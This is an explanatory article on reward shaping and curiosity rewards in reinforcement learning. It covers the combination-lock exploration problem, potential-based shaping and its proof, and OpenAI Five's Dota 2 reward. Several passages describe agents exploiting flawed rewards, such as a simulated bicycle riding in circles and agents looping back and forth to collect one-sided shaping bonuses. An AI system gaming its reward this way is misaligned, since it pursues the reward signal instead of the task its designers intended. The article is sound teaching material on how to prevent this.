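# Reward shaping and curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

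## Why agents learn slowly from rare rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that earned high rewards. This works well when informative rewards arrive often, but badly when the only one comes at the end of a long task, because an untrained program acting at random may never get that far. Reward shaping and curiosity rewards are two ways to address this problem. Both give the program extra reward before the task is finished, shaping for progress towards the goal and curiosity for encountering something new.

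### States, actions and returns

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the field's standard terms. The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. At each step the agent observes all or part of the state, takes an action, receives a single number called the reward, and enters a new state. An episode is one run from start to finish. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and it may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability.

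The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole episode, and the name for that total is the return. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the twentieth step adds 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, to the return. With γ = 0.9, it adds only about 0.14, so γ largely determines how far ahead the agent should look. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

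The action with the highest immediate reward can lead to a lower return. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) includes a test problem designed this way. The agent must take the correct action at each of H steps. Each correct action gives a reward of −1/H, except the last, which gives 10. A wrong action gives a reward of 0 but moves the agent into a row of dead states, where every reward is 0 until the episode ends. An agent that considered only the next reward would choose the wrong action at the first step, because 0 is greater than −1/H. Yet for H = 20, the full correct sequence returns 10 − 19/20 = 9.05 without discounting, while an immediate mistake returns 0.

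To act on returns the agent needs some estimate of them in advance. Many algorithms keep an action value, written Q(s,a): the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Given accurate action values for an optimal policy, choosing well is easy, because the agent just takes the action with the highest value in the current state. At the start it has no such values. It begins with guesses, often all zero, and corrects them after every step. One common correction, called Q-learning, runs as follows. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then replaces its old estimate by

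Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The part in brackets is the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect, namely the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α, say 0.1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes at once. Suppose the old estimate is 0.5, the reward is 0, the best next action has value 0.8 and γ is 0.99. The new evidence comes to 0.792, the gap is 0.292, and the estimate rises to about 0.529.

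An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never discover that its early guesses were wrong. So it must sometimes explore by trying actions that look worse. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise.

### A lock that pays only at the end

The task reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is the reward for doing what the designer wants, such as +1 for winning a game. It is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere, so that random behaviour seldom earns any. Sparse rewards make it difficult for the agent to find the reward (the exploration problem) and then to work out which of its earlier actions earned it (the credit assignment problem).

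For example, a lock might open only after an agent makes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. Opening it gives a reward of 1, and a wrong choice ends the attempt with no reward. An agent choosing at random gets all 20 right with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so it needs about 1,050,000 attempts on average to get its first reward. At one attempt per second, that takes about twelve days. Ten more choices would raise the average to over a billion attempts.

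The update rule doesn't change any estimates during those twelve days. They all start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, so the bracket contains 0 + γ·0 − 0. The estimates therefore guide the agent no better on its millionth attempt than on its first.

Theorists call this problem the combination lock, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses it to show where occasional random exploration, as in ε-greedy, fails. When each decision stands alone, ε-greedy is inefficient but still learns, because every random try gives a little information about one action. In a lock with H choices, any method that does not adapt its exploration to what it has observed must guess all H correctly in the same episode, and the number of episodes it needs grows at least as fast as 2^H. The length of the sequence makes the lock hard, even though it has only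 two actions at each step and a couple of dozen states, which is tiny by the field's standards.

In some tasks, the agent can sometimes recover from a wrong step. *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a benchmark in which the agent starts next to the left end of a row of N states and can step left or right. An episode lasts only N + 9 steps, so the agent can take at most five steps back and still reach the right end. The number of steps that random play needs to get there therefore still grows exponentially with N. The paper gives this number as 2^(N−2), but that is the figure for an unbroken run of right moves, and it is too high for an agent that can step back and recover.

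The chain also has a small reward that can mislead the agent. The left end, one step from the start, gives a reward of 1/1000, while the distant right end gives 1. The agent soon finds the small reward, and its estimates begin to favour going left, which discourages further exploration. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests its algorithm on a lock with the same kind of misleading reward: two sequences lead away from the start, one ending in a reward of 0.25 and the other in a reward of 1, and any wrong step sends the agent to a state from which it cannot return. So a task can be hard to explore even when the agent finds some reward early, if that reward draws it away from a larger one.

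### Working out which action earned the reward

Suppose the agent does open the 20-choice lock by luck. The update rule makes poor use of this one success, because only the final choice, which led directly to the reward, gains value. The nineteenth gains some on the next attempt that reaches that part of the lock, because it now leads to a state with a positive value, and the eighteenth gains some on the next such attempt. Value travels back one step at a time, so the first choice stays at zero until at least the twentieth such attempt. Until value reaches the early choices, the agent makes them at random, and most of its attempts end long before they reach the part it has learned about.

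Some algorithms speed this up by crediting the last several actions together. That is fair in the lock, where all 20 choices were necessary, but it is often wrong in other problems. Pignatelli and colleagues give an example in which the agent makes several choices but only the first determines whether it ends at the reward. Spreading credit evenly over the whole path would raise the value of later actions that had no influence. To learn that only the first action matters, the agent must compare many episodes, including some with the same first action and different later ones, and with sparse reward it has few successes to compare. Chance makes this harder, since a good outcome can follow a bad decision.

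Laud (2004) suggests in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that credit assignment may be the biggest challenge in reinforcement learning. He uses the term "reward horizon" for the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its value accurately. For the first choice in the lock, this delay lasts the whole sequence.

If the lock clicks after each correct choice, and each click gives the agent a small reward, the agent can repeat the choices it already knows and test one more on each attempt. Guessing randomly between two options takes two tries on average, so 20 choices take about 40 attempts instead of 1,050,000. (An agent that also avoids repeating a wrong guess needs about 30, since with two options one failure reveals the answer.) The clicks address both difficulties, because the agent finds a reward almost immediately and each reward follows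 the action that earned it, which shortens the horizon from 20 choices to one.

The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the click is never wrong and marks every step. Few real tasks come with a signal like that, and most of the effort goes into finding a substitute.

### Two sources of extra reward

A shaping reward is a reward that a designer adds to the task reward to mark progress towards the goal. Laud gives the example of a trainer who feeds an animal for approaching a lever. The animal will press the lever sooner than if the trainer had waited for it to do so by accident. Shaping needs a designer who can recognise progress, but the designer often doesn't need to know which actions produce it. For example, it is easy to measure whether a robot's hand is getting closer to a cup, but much harder to write down the motor commands that bring it there. The lock is an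 exception, because someone who knows which choices are correct could simply open it.

An intrinsic reward needs no such knowledge, because it comes from the agent's own experience or predictions, regardless of success at the task. One kind, prediction-error curiosity, equals the error in the agent's forecast of what happens next. Another, the novelty bonus, is larger for what the agent has rarely encountered and needs only a record of the agent's experience. If the lock no longer clicks but the agent can see which position it has reached, the record may show hundreds of visits to the second position and two to the ninth after a few hundred attempts. A larger bonus for rarely visited positions then rewards the agent for repeating the actions that took it to the ninth, even without knowing whether that position leads anywhere. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision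 Making* shows that, with suitable bonuses built from past data, the amount of experience needed to learn grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, whereas blind guessing takes on the order of 2^H attempts.

How much a novelty reward helps depends on what the agent can observe. If the agent sees only a closed lock until it opens, all its failures look alike, and a record of them can at best stop it from trying the same combination twice. That halves the average number of attempts, to about 524,000. A novelty reward also favors unfamiliar states whether or not they lead to the goal. In a lock, the unfamiliar positions happen to lie on the way to the reward, but in a building with a thousand empty rooms, exploring most of what is new doesn't help.

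Whichever kind the designer picks, the usual way to apply it is to add it to the task reward at every step:

total reward = task reward + β × added reward

The number β sets the weight of the added reward. The learning rule is the same, except that the total reward replaces r, so this works with almost any algorithm. But the agent now maximises the return of the total reward, and nothing in the update separates the part the designer cares about from the part that was only meant to help.

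Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) say that an added reward should make the problem easier to solve without changing its optimal policy. Such a reward may improve sample efficiency by helping the agent reach the same goal with less experience. But an added reward can also make the problem easier to solve while changing which behaviour is best.

The clicking lock can do either. Let each click count 1 and set β = 0.1. If the agent can only go forward or fail, making the 20 correct choices remains the best policy, because it earns every click and the final reward. Now suppose the agent can also undo its last choice, which takes one step, and the lock clicks again when the agent repeats that choice. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, opening the lock directly gives a return of about 2.6, while making and undoing the first choice forever gives about 5.0. The best policy now never opens the lock,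 and a better learning algorithm would only reach that policy sooner. Opening the lock is the best policy again only if β is below about 0.02.

Designers can tune β by this sort of calculation only in a toy problem, where they can work out every return by hand. Potential-based shaping is more dependable. It adds reward when the agent makes progress, subtracts reward when the agent loses progress, and provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Most added rewards lack such a proof, and for those, faster learning is not enough evidence of success, because an agent can quickly become very good at collecting the added reward. Designers have to measure the task reward separately.

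## Learning to ride a bicycle and the theory of shaping rewards

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. The agent learned to balance from penalties for falling. When they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal, it began to ride in circles.

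### Balancing with only a penalty for falling

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing task. At each time step the agent received five numbers: the bicycle's lean angle, the speed and acceleration of the lean, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast the handlebars were turning. It then chose one of nine combinations of how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight to one side. The simulation added some noise. The only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations but made balancing harder for the agent.

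An agent learns little from a fall about which of its moves caused it. In Randløv's example, an agent turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back again, and then falls. Some of these moves may have caused the fall and others may have delayed it, but the same penalty follows them all.

Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that resembles Q-learning but updates each estimate with the value of the action the agent takes next, instead of the value of the best action. It also keeps an eligibility trace for each choice, which grows when the agent makes that choice and then decays exponentially. Randløv says that a trace typically halves in about 35 time steps. When a penalty arrives, the algorithm adjusts the value of each choice in proportion to its trace, so more recent choices generally get more of the blame.

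The agent learned slowly at first, and in one run the longest of its first 151 rides covered 7 metres. Training stopped when it could balance for 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. Randløv estimates from the average learning curve of 40 agents that learning took about 500 falls. Cook (2004), who also built controllers for a simulated bicycle, reports that an earlier reinforcement learning approach, probably the same one, took 1,700 practice rides. The two figures may describe different versions of the experiment, so the learning time is uncertain by a factor of about three.

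An untrained agent falls off all the time, and every fall gives it some information, so it did not need a shaping reward to learn to balance. It did need one to learn to ride to a distant goal, because an untrained agent almost never gets there.

### Why the bicycle went in circles

The goal was 1,000 metres from the start. Randløv and Alstrøm used one neural network for balancing and another for steering. They added a reward for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalise the agent for riding away from it. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, which earned it rewards (Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides on the theory of shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

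Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. On each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets about 40 metres closer and then 40 metres further away, so it earns 40 points. A circle with a radius of 50 metres earns it 100 points per lap. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points, but only once. Without discounting, the circling agent matches that total after 25 laps of the small circle or 10 laps of the large one, and it earns more with every further lap.

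With discounting, an agent that puts little weight on later rewards could still do better under such a reward by heading straight for the goal than by circling, because the straight ride earns points about three times as fast per metre. But circling keeps earning points for as long as the agent can stay upright, and an agent that has only just learned to balance may discover circling long before it discovers the goal.

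Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step earns −1, except the last step into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage the agent to go right, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each step right except the last. A step right followed by a step left then earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. The agent can repeat these two steps forever, so increasing the reward for the goal from 100 to 1,000 or 1,000,000 would not help.

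The designer can remove the loop by subtracting 3 from the reward for every move to the left. A step right and a step back then earn (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without the added rewards. The agent still gets an immediate bonus for moving right, but loses it if it returns. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually train an agent to balance and ride to the goal.

### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

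Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states. Without discounting, the shaping reward is the height the agent gains or loses at each step, so a walk that returns to its starting point earns nothing overall.

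When rewards are discounted, the factor γ in front of Φ(s′) keeps the sum at zero. For example, if γ = 0.9, Φ(far) = 0 and Φ(near) = 10, moving from "far" to "near" earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The move back happens one step later, so its discounted value is 0.9 × −10 = −9, and the loop adds up to 9 − 9 = 0.

The example now adds a goal one step beyond "near", with a task reward of 20 and a potential of 0. The table compares potential-based shaping with a rule that gives a reward of 9 for every move from far to near and no penalty for going back. Each entry is the discounted return of an agent that starts far from the goal.

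| Behaviour | Task reward alone | With 9 added for each approach | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, then enter the goal | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Approach and retreat forever | 0 | 47.4 | 0 |
| Approach, then stay near forever | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Under the one-sided rule, the best behaviour is to go back and forth, as it was for the bicycle. Under potential-based shaping, the returns match those for the task reward alone because the starting potential is 0. Even staying near the goal gains nothing, because the agent loses 1 point for each step it stays there (0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1), and over time these discounted losses cancel the 9 points it received for arriving.

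Leaving γ out of the formula would make the loop worthwhile again. The agent would gain 10 points for approaching and lose 10 for retreating, but the loss would come a step later and count for only 9, so each loop would gain it 1 point.

### The proof

The same cancellation happens on any path. Let Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ be the potentials of the states the agent passes through. The discounted shaping rewards for the first three steps add up to

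(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps only γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀ remains. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ_T shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, setting the potential of the final state to zero removes that term. In both cases the total is −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started, so no policy can change it.

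The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning problems, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Let M be such a process with task reward R, and let M′ be the same process with reward R + F. If F has the potential-based form, M and M′ have exactly the same optimal policies.

Klassen's slides give a proof that also shows what happens to the action values. The optimal action values Q* satisfy the Bellman equation:

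Q*(s,a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′,a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the brackets contain the sum towards which Q-learning moves its estimates. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward R + F. The equation therefore has exactly the form of the Bellman equation for M′, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The optimal action values of the shaped problem are

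Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)

The potential depends on the state but not on the action, so shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. If two actions are worth 5 and 4 in a state with potential 10, they are worth −5 and −6 after shaping, and the first is still better by 1.

The same shift applies to the values of any policy. A policy whose return falls 0.3 short of the optimum with shaping also falls 0.3 short without it. This matters in practice because most agents never reach an exact optimum. However, the theorem holds even if the task reward is badly designed, so shaping preserves any mistakes in that reward.

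### Whether other shaping rewards can be safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary to guarantee an optimal policy when the designer knows nothing more about the problem. Without this form, a shaping reward may lead to a suboptimal policy in some problems, though not necessarily in all. In the clicking lock, for example, rewarding clicks didn't change the optimal policy when their weight was below about 0.02, but finding that limit required knowing exactly how the lock worked.

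Comparing routes shows where the potential-based form comes from. Suppose the total discounted shaping reward from a state to the end of the episode is the same on every route, and call this total −Φ(s). A route that begins with a step to s′ then collects F(s,s′) on that step and −γΦ(s′) on the rest. These must add up to −Φ(s), so

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the potential-based form. With any other shaping reward, some pair of routes must have different shaping totals. If the first route pays 2 more in shaping reward than the second, a task can be constructed in which the second earns 1 more in task reward. The agent should then take the second route, but with shaping the first earns 1 more in total.

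### The grid-world experiments

Ng and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent could try to move north, south, east or west. Each attempt succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise sent the agent in a random direction. Every step gave a reward of -1, and there was no discounting, so the best policy reached the goal in the fewest steps on average.

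A good potential should approximate the optimal value of each state, which here is minus the expected number of steps to the goal. From most squares, an attempt to move towards the goal brings the agent about 0.8 squares closer on average. The researchers therefore used

Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical moves. On a 10 × 10 grid, the start is 18 moves from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. Each square of progress raises the potential by 1.25, so a step closer earns −1 + 1.25 = +0.25 and a step away earns −1 − 1.25 = −2.25.

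They also tried half this potential, to test a less accurate estimate. A step closer then earns −0.375 and a step away −1.625. The shaped agents learned faster than agents without shaping.

In a harder version the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential depended on how many of these five subgoals it had completed:

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

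Here n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The designer doesn't need to know how far away the next flag is, only how many the agent has collected. The method can therefore be used where distance is hard to define, although the agent gets no guidance between flags. The researchers also tested a more finely tuned estimate.

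### Why shaping speeds up learning

Shaping can speed up learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Ng and colleagues proved under what conditions shaping preserves the best policy but showed faster learning only by experiment. Wiewiora offers an explanation of why shaping affects learning in agents that store their estimates in a table.

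Wiewiora compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with the estimates Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with the estimates Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. He proves that if the two have the same experiences, they change their estimates by the same amount at every step.

For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the task reward is 0, and Q₀ is 0 everywhere. When the shaped agent moves from the far state to the near state, it receives a shaping reward of 9. Its old estimate was 0, so the gap is 9 and the estimate rises to 0.9. The other agent receives no reward for the move, but its estimates for actions in the near state start at 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, its gap is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate also rises to 0.9.

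If both agents now go back to the far state, where the best estimate is 0.9, the shaped agent's gap is −10 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = −9.19. The other agent's gap is 0.9 × 0.9 − 10, which is also −9.19. Wiewiora's proof extends this equality step by step to any sequence of experiences.

The agents also behave alike. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the difference between any two actions' estimates is the same for both agents. Most common ways of choosing actions, including ε-greedy, depend only on these differences. Wiewiora concludes that designers can start the estimates at the potential and leave out the shaping reward when a problem has a limited number of separate states. The result also covers Sarsa and algorithms with eligibility traces, the kind that Randløv and Alstrøm used. In problems with continuous states, where a neural network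 or similar method replaces the table, he suggests that shaping may still have an advantage.

Potential-based shaping therefore works like an initial guess, which the agent gradually replaces with what it learns from experience. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that an agent may need exponentially many steps to find the goal for the first time if its initial estimates are too low, but only polynomially many if they are too high and the environment has no randomness. With high estimates, the agent keeps trying new actions, because when an action turns out badly its estimate falls and the untried actions look better. The 20-choice lock was so hard partly because the agent's estimates started at zero, below the true value of the correct choices.

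If the guess Φ(s) equaled the optimal value of every state, learning would be almost trivial. After shaping, the best action in each state would have a value of 0 and every worse action would have a negative value, so the agent could find the best action by comparing only average immediate rewards.

### How the reward horizon affects learning time

Laud and DeJong measure this effect with the reward horizon, the delay before accurate feedback. A problem has a reward horizon of H if, from any state that an optimal policy may visit, looking H steps ahead is enough to identify the best first action with only a small chance of error. The best action must also stand out clearly from the noise, because otherwise the agent would need far too many samples to identify it.

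Shaping can shorten the horizon considerably. In the grid world without shaping, every step earns −1, so the reward for a single step doesn't show which direction is better. With the full potential, an attempt to move towards the goal earns about 0 on average and an attempt to move away earns about −2. The agent can then learn the better direction from the rewards for single steps, although it needs several samples because its moves sometimes fail.

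Laud and DeJong show how much this matters with a simple algorithm. From the current state, it samples every possible policy that lasts H steps and takes the first action of the best one. Once it has worked out what to do in the early states, it reaches later ones more often and can work those out too. If actions have predictable results, the number of policies to compare in each state is the number of actions raised to the power H. The 20-choice lock has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, policies at a horizon of 20, but only two at a horizon of one. An agent with nine actions, like the bicycle rider, would have nine policies at a horizon of one and 59,049 at a horizon of five.

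The algorithm's learning time grows exponentially with the horizon. It also depends on the size of the critical region, the set of states that an optimal policy may visit, rather than on the total number of states. On a 50 × 50 grid where moves never fail, an optimal route passes through 99 of the 2,500 squares. With a short horizon, the agent can learn what to do on this route and ignore most of the other squares.

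These bounds apply to an algorithm designed for the proof. According to the paper, the effect on conventional algorithms is harder to analyse, but ordinary Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration also benefits from a shorter horizon. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta and colleagues, 2022) later analysed agents that explore with a bonus for unfamiliar states. It showed that a reasonable estimate of each state's value can reduce the experience such an agent needs, because the agent can avoid exploring places that the estimate marks as poor.

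Neither analysis shows that a given shaping reward will help. A potential based on distance can lead an agent into a dead end separated from the goal by a wall, and the agent then has to unlearn its preference for the dead end. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate that starts 10 points too high needs 22 updates to come within 1 point of the true value, even if every update has the correct target. In such a case, the potential slows learning, although it doesn't change the optimal policy.

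### How episodes end, and where the potential starts

The proof relies on the potential being zero wherever an episode ends, a condition that Grześ (2017) examined in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. This condition is easy to overlook when the potential is based on distance. Suppose the potential is minus the bicycle's distance to the goal in metres, with no discounting. The agent starts at a potential of −1,000, rides 400 metres closer and falls. If the potential stays at −600 after the fall, the agent has earned 400 points of shaping reward. Suppose the agent could also have got off safely at the start, ending the episode with no penalty and no shaping reward. If the penalty for falling is 1 point, getting off is better under the task reward, but crashing is better by 399 points under the shaped reward.

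Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this. The crash then earns 0 − (−600) = 600 points, which brings the total shaping reward to 1,000. Getting off at the start and reaching the goal also earn 1,000. Because the shaping rewards are the same in all three cases, getting off is once again 1 point better than crashing.

Rewarding a crash with 600 points still teaches a beginner poorly. By Wiewiora's result, it is equivalent to initializing the agent's value estimates to −1,000 near the start, so anything that ends the ride at once looks like a large improvement. Adding 1,000 to the potential of every non-terminal state removes this incentive. The agent then loses 400 points for the same crash, and its initial estimates rise as it approaches the goal.

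Adding a constant c to the potential doesn't change which unfinished states it favours, or by how much, and the optimal policy stays the same. But an agent could learn quickly with one version and very slowly with the other. With discounting, the constant changes the shaping reward by (γ − 1)c at every step that doesn't end the task. For γ = 0.99 and c = 1,000, this lowers the reward by 10 points per step. Müller and Kudenko (2025) analysed such shifts and found that how useful a potential is depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task reward. The designer therefore has to choose the offset as well as the shape of the potential.

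### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but designers often want to improve it as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that a potential can change over time without altering the optimal policies. The shaping reward must then use the potential of each state at the time the agent arrived there:

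F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

where t and t′ are the arrival times in the old and new states. The sum still telescopes, because the potential that the agent receives on entering a state is the one it pays back on leaving.

Mixing potentials from different times breaks the cancellation. Suppose the agent moves from far to near and earns 9 points as before. While it is there, the designer lowers the near state's potential from 10 to 4. If the agent loses only 4 points when it leaves, the loop earns 9 − 0.9 × 4 = 5.4. If it loses the original 10, the loop earns zero. Shaping with a changing potential is also no longer exactly equivalent to setting initial estimates, since an agent sets those only once.

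Another extension was meant to turn arbitrary advice into a potential. A designer might want to reward particular actions, such as steering left at a junction, instead of particular states. If the potential depends on the action, shaping shifts each action's value by a different amount, which can change their ranking. For example, if two actions are worth 5 and 4 and their potentials are 3 and 0, their shaped values are 2 and 4, and the agent chooses the worse one unless it adds the potentials back first. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed learning a changing, action-dependent potential from any advice the designer supplies. Behboudian and colleagues (2020) found that this method could still alter the optimal policy.

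Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods whose added rewards may change during training, including novelty bonuses and rewards that large AI models help to design. These rewards often change as the agent's estimates improve or as unfamiliar states become familiar. The classical guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy applies to a fixed potential, so designers have to check separately whether a changing reward also preserves it.

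Bahrpeyma also considers whether these guarantees hold in the software that modern agents use. Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which they learn repeatedly. If the buffer stores shaping rewards and the potential later changes, the agent may learn from a mixture of old and new rewards. The agent can avoid this by recomputing the shaping reward with the current potential each time it reuses an experience.

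Many systems also rescale rewards to keep learning stable. Dividing every reward by the same positive number is harmless, but clipping large values can cause problems. If the software limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the 9 points for approaching become 1 and the 10-point penalty for retreating becomes −1. With γ = 0.9, each loop now yields 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent can again gain from going back and forth. Clipping can therefore remove the guarantee even when the designer has chosen a valid potential. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still unresolved how quickly a shaping reward can change without making the agent's learning unstable, even when the guarantee holds.

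## Shaped rewards for Dota 2 and for robots

In April 2019 a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. It had learned from 21 separately weighted rewards, which its designers chose using their knowledge of the game. The theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't cover the combined reward, or most of the rewards that engineers use to train robots. Designers of such systems usually set the weights by hand and then measure the agent's performance on the task itself to see whether it has learned what they wanted.

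### The reward for Dota 2

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five. Each team in Dota 2 has five players, who each control one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times a second, so it takes about 20,000 steps per game. It learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones.

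OpenAI wanted the program to win as often as possible, but a single reward after 20,000 steps says little about which steps mattered. The designers therefore rewarded events that human players generally agree are good. These are the main ones:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Taking the enemy's ancient from full health to none | 5 | Whole team |
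| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a defensive tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Gaining one experience point | 0.002 | One hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Each second outside an assigned part of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

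The reward for a kill is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. Health counts for more when a hero has less of it left. By the formula in the paper, a hero loses about 0.10 points with the first tenth of its health and about 0.44 with the last tenth.

OpenAI modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping. The health term roughly follows the pattern, since a hero that is hurt and then heals regains the reward it lost. The gold term doesn't, because a hero earns reward for gaining gold but loses none when it spends or loses that gold. The bicycle learned to ride in circles because its reward was one-sided in the same way. At the start of a game, gaining 833 gold earns a hero 5 points, the same as winning.

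The system also adjusts these weighted rewards in three ways. The first adjustment subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, which makes the game zero-sum, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. If a team destroys a tower worth 3 points, each attacker gets 3 and each defender gets −3, so the defenders have an incentive to protect the tower. Without the subtraction, two copies of the same program could both earn high rewards by gathering gold and leaving each other alone.

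Another adjustment corrects for time. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and earn far more reward late on, so the agent would mostly learn about the later stages. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes and about 0.10 after 45. A tower worth 4.5 points at the start is then worth about 0.45, while winning is still worth 5, so winning matters more relative to everything else as the game goes on.

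The last adjustment, called team spirit, sets how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0, the first hero keeps the whole point. With τ = 0.3, it receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06, and with τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. OpenAI ultimately wanted τ = 1, because the team wins or loses together. But a beginner learns more easily from rewards for its own actions, since a teammate's success tells it nothing about what it did. In small tests, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at the very start, and those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. OpenAI Five's own training raised τ from 0.3 to 1.

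These settings could interact in unplanned ways. When OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch, with team spirit τ starting again at 0.3, the agent got worse as it learned to use a valuable sword. The sword drops when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up. The original agent had not encountered it until team spirit reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that the sword made rewards more variable and so harder for the agent to predict.

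### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI also trained an agent with no reward except for winning or losing, which needed a higher discount factor. These small experiments normally used γ = 0.9993, which gives a horizon of about three minutes and shrinks a reward 20,000 steps away to less than a millionth of its value. OpenAI raised γ to 0.99996, a horizon of about an hour, so that the same reward would keep about 45% of its value.

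The agent learned to play, which surprised the researchers. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The agent reached 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program that can beat beginners and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions. It played the opening less effectively than the agent trained with shaped rewards, but it learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game, nearer to the only reward it received.

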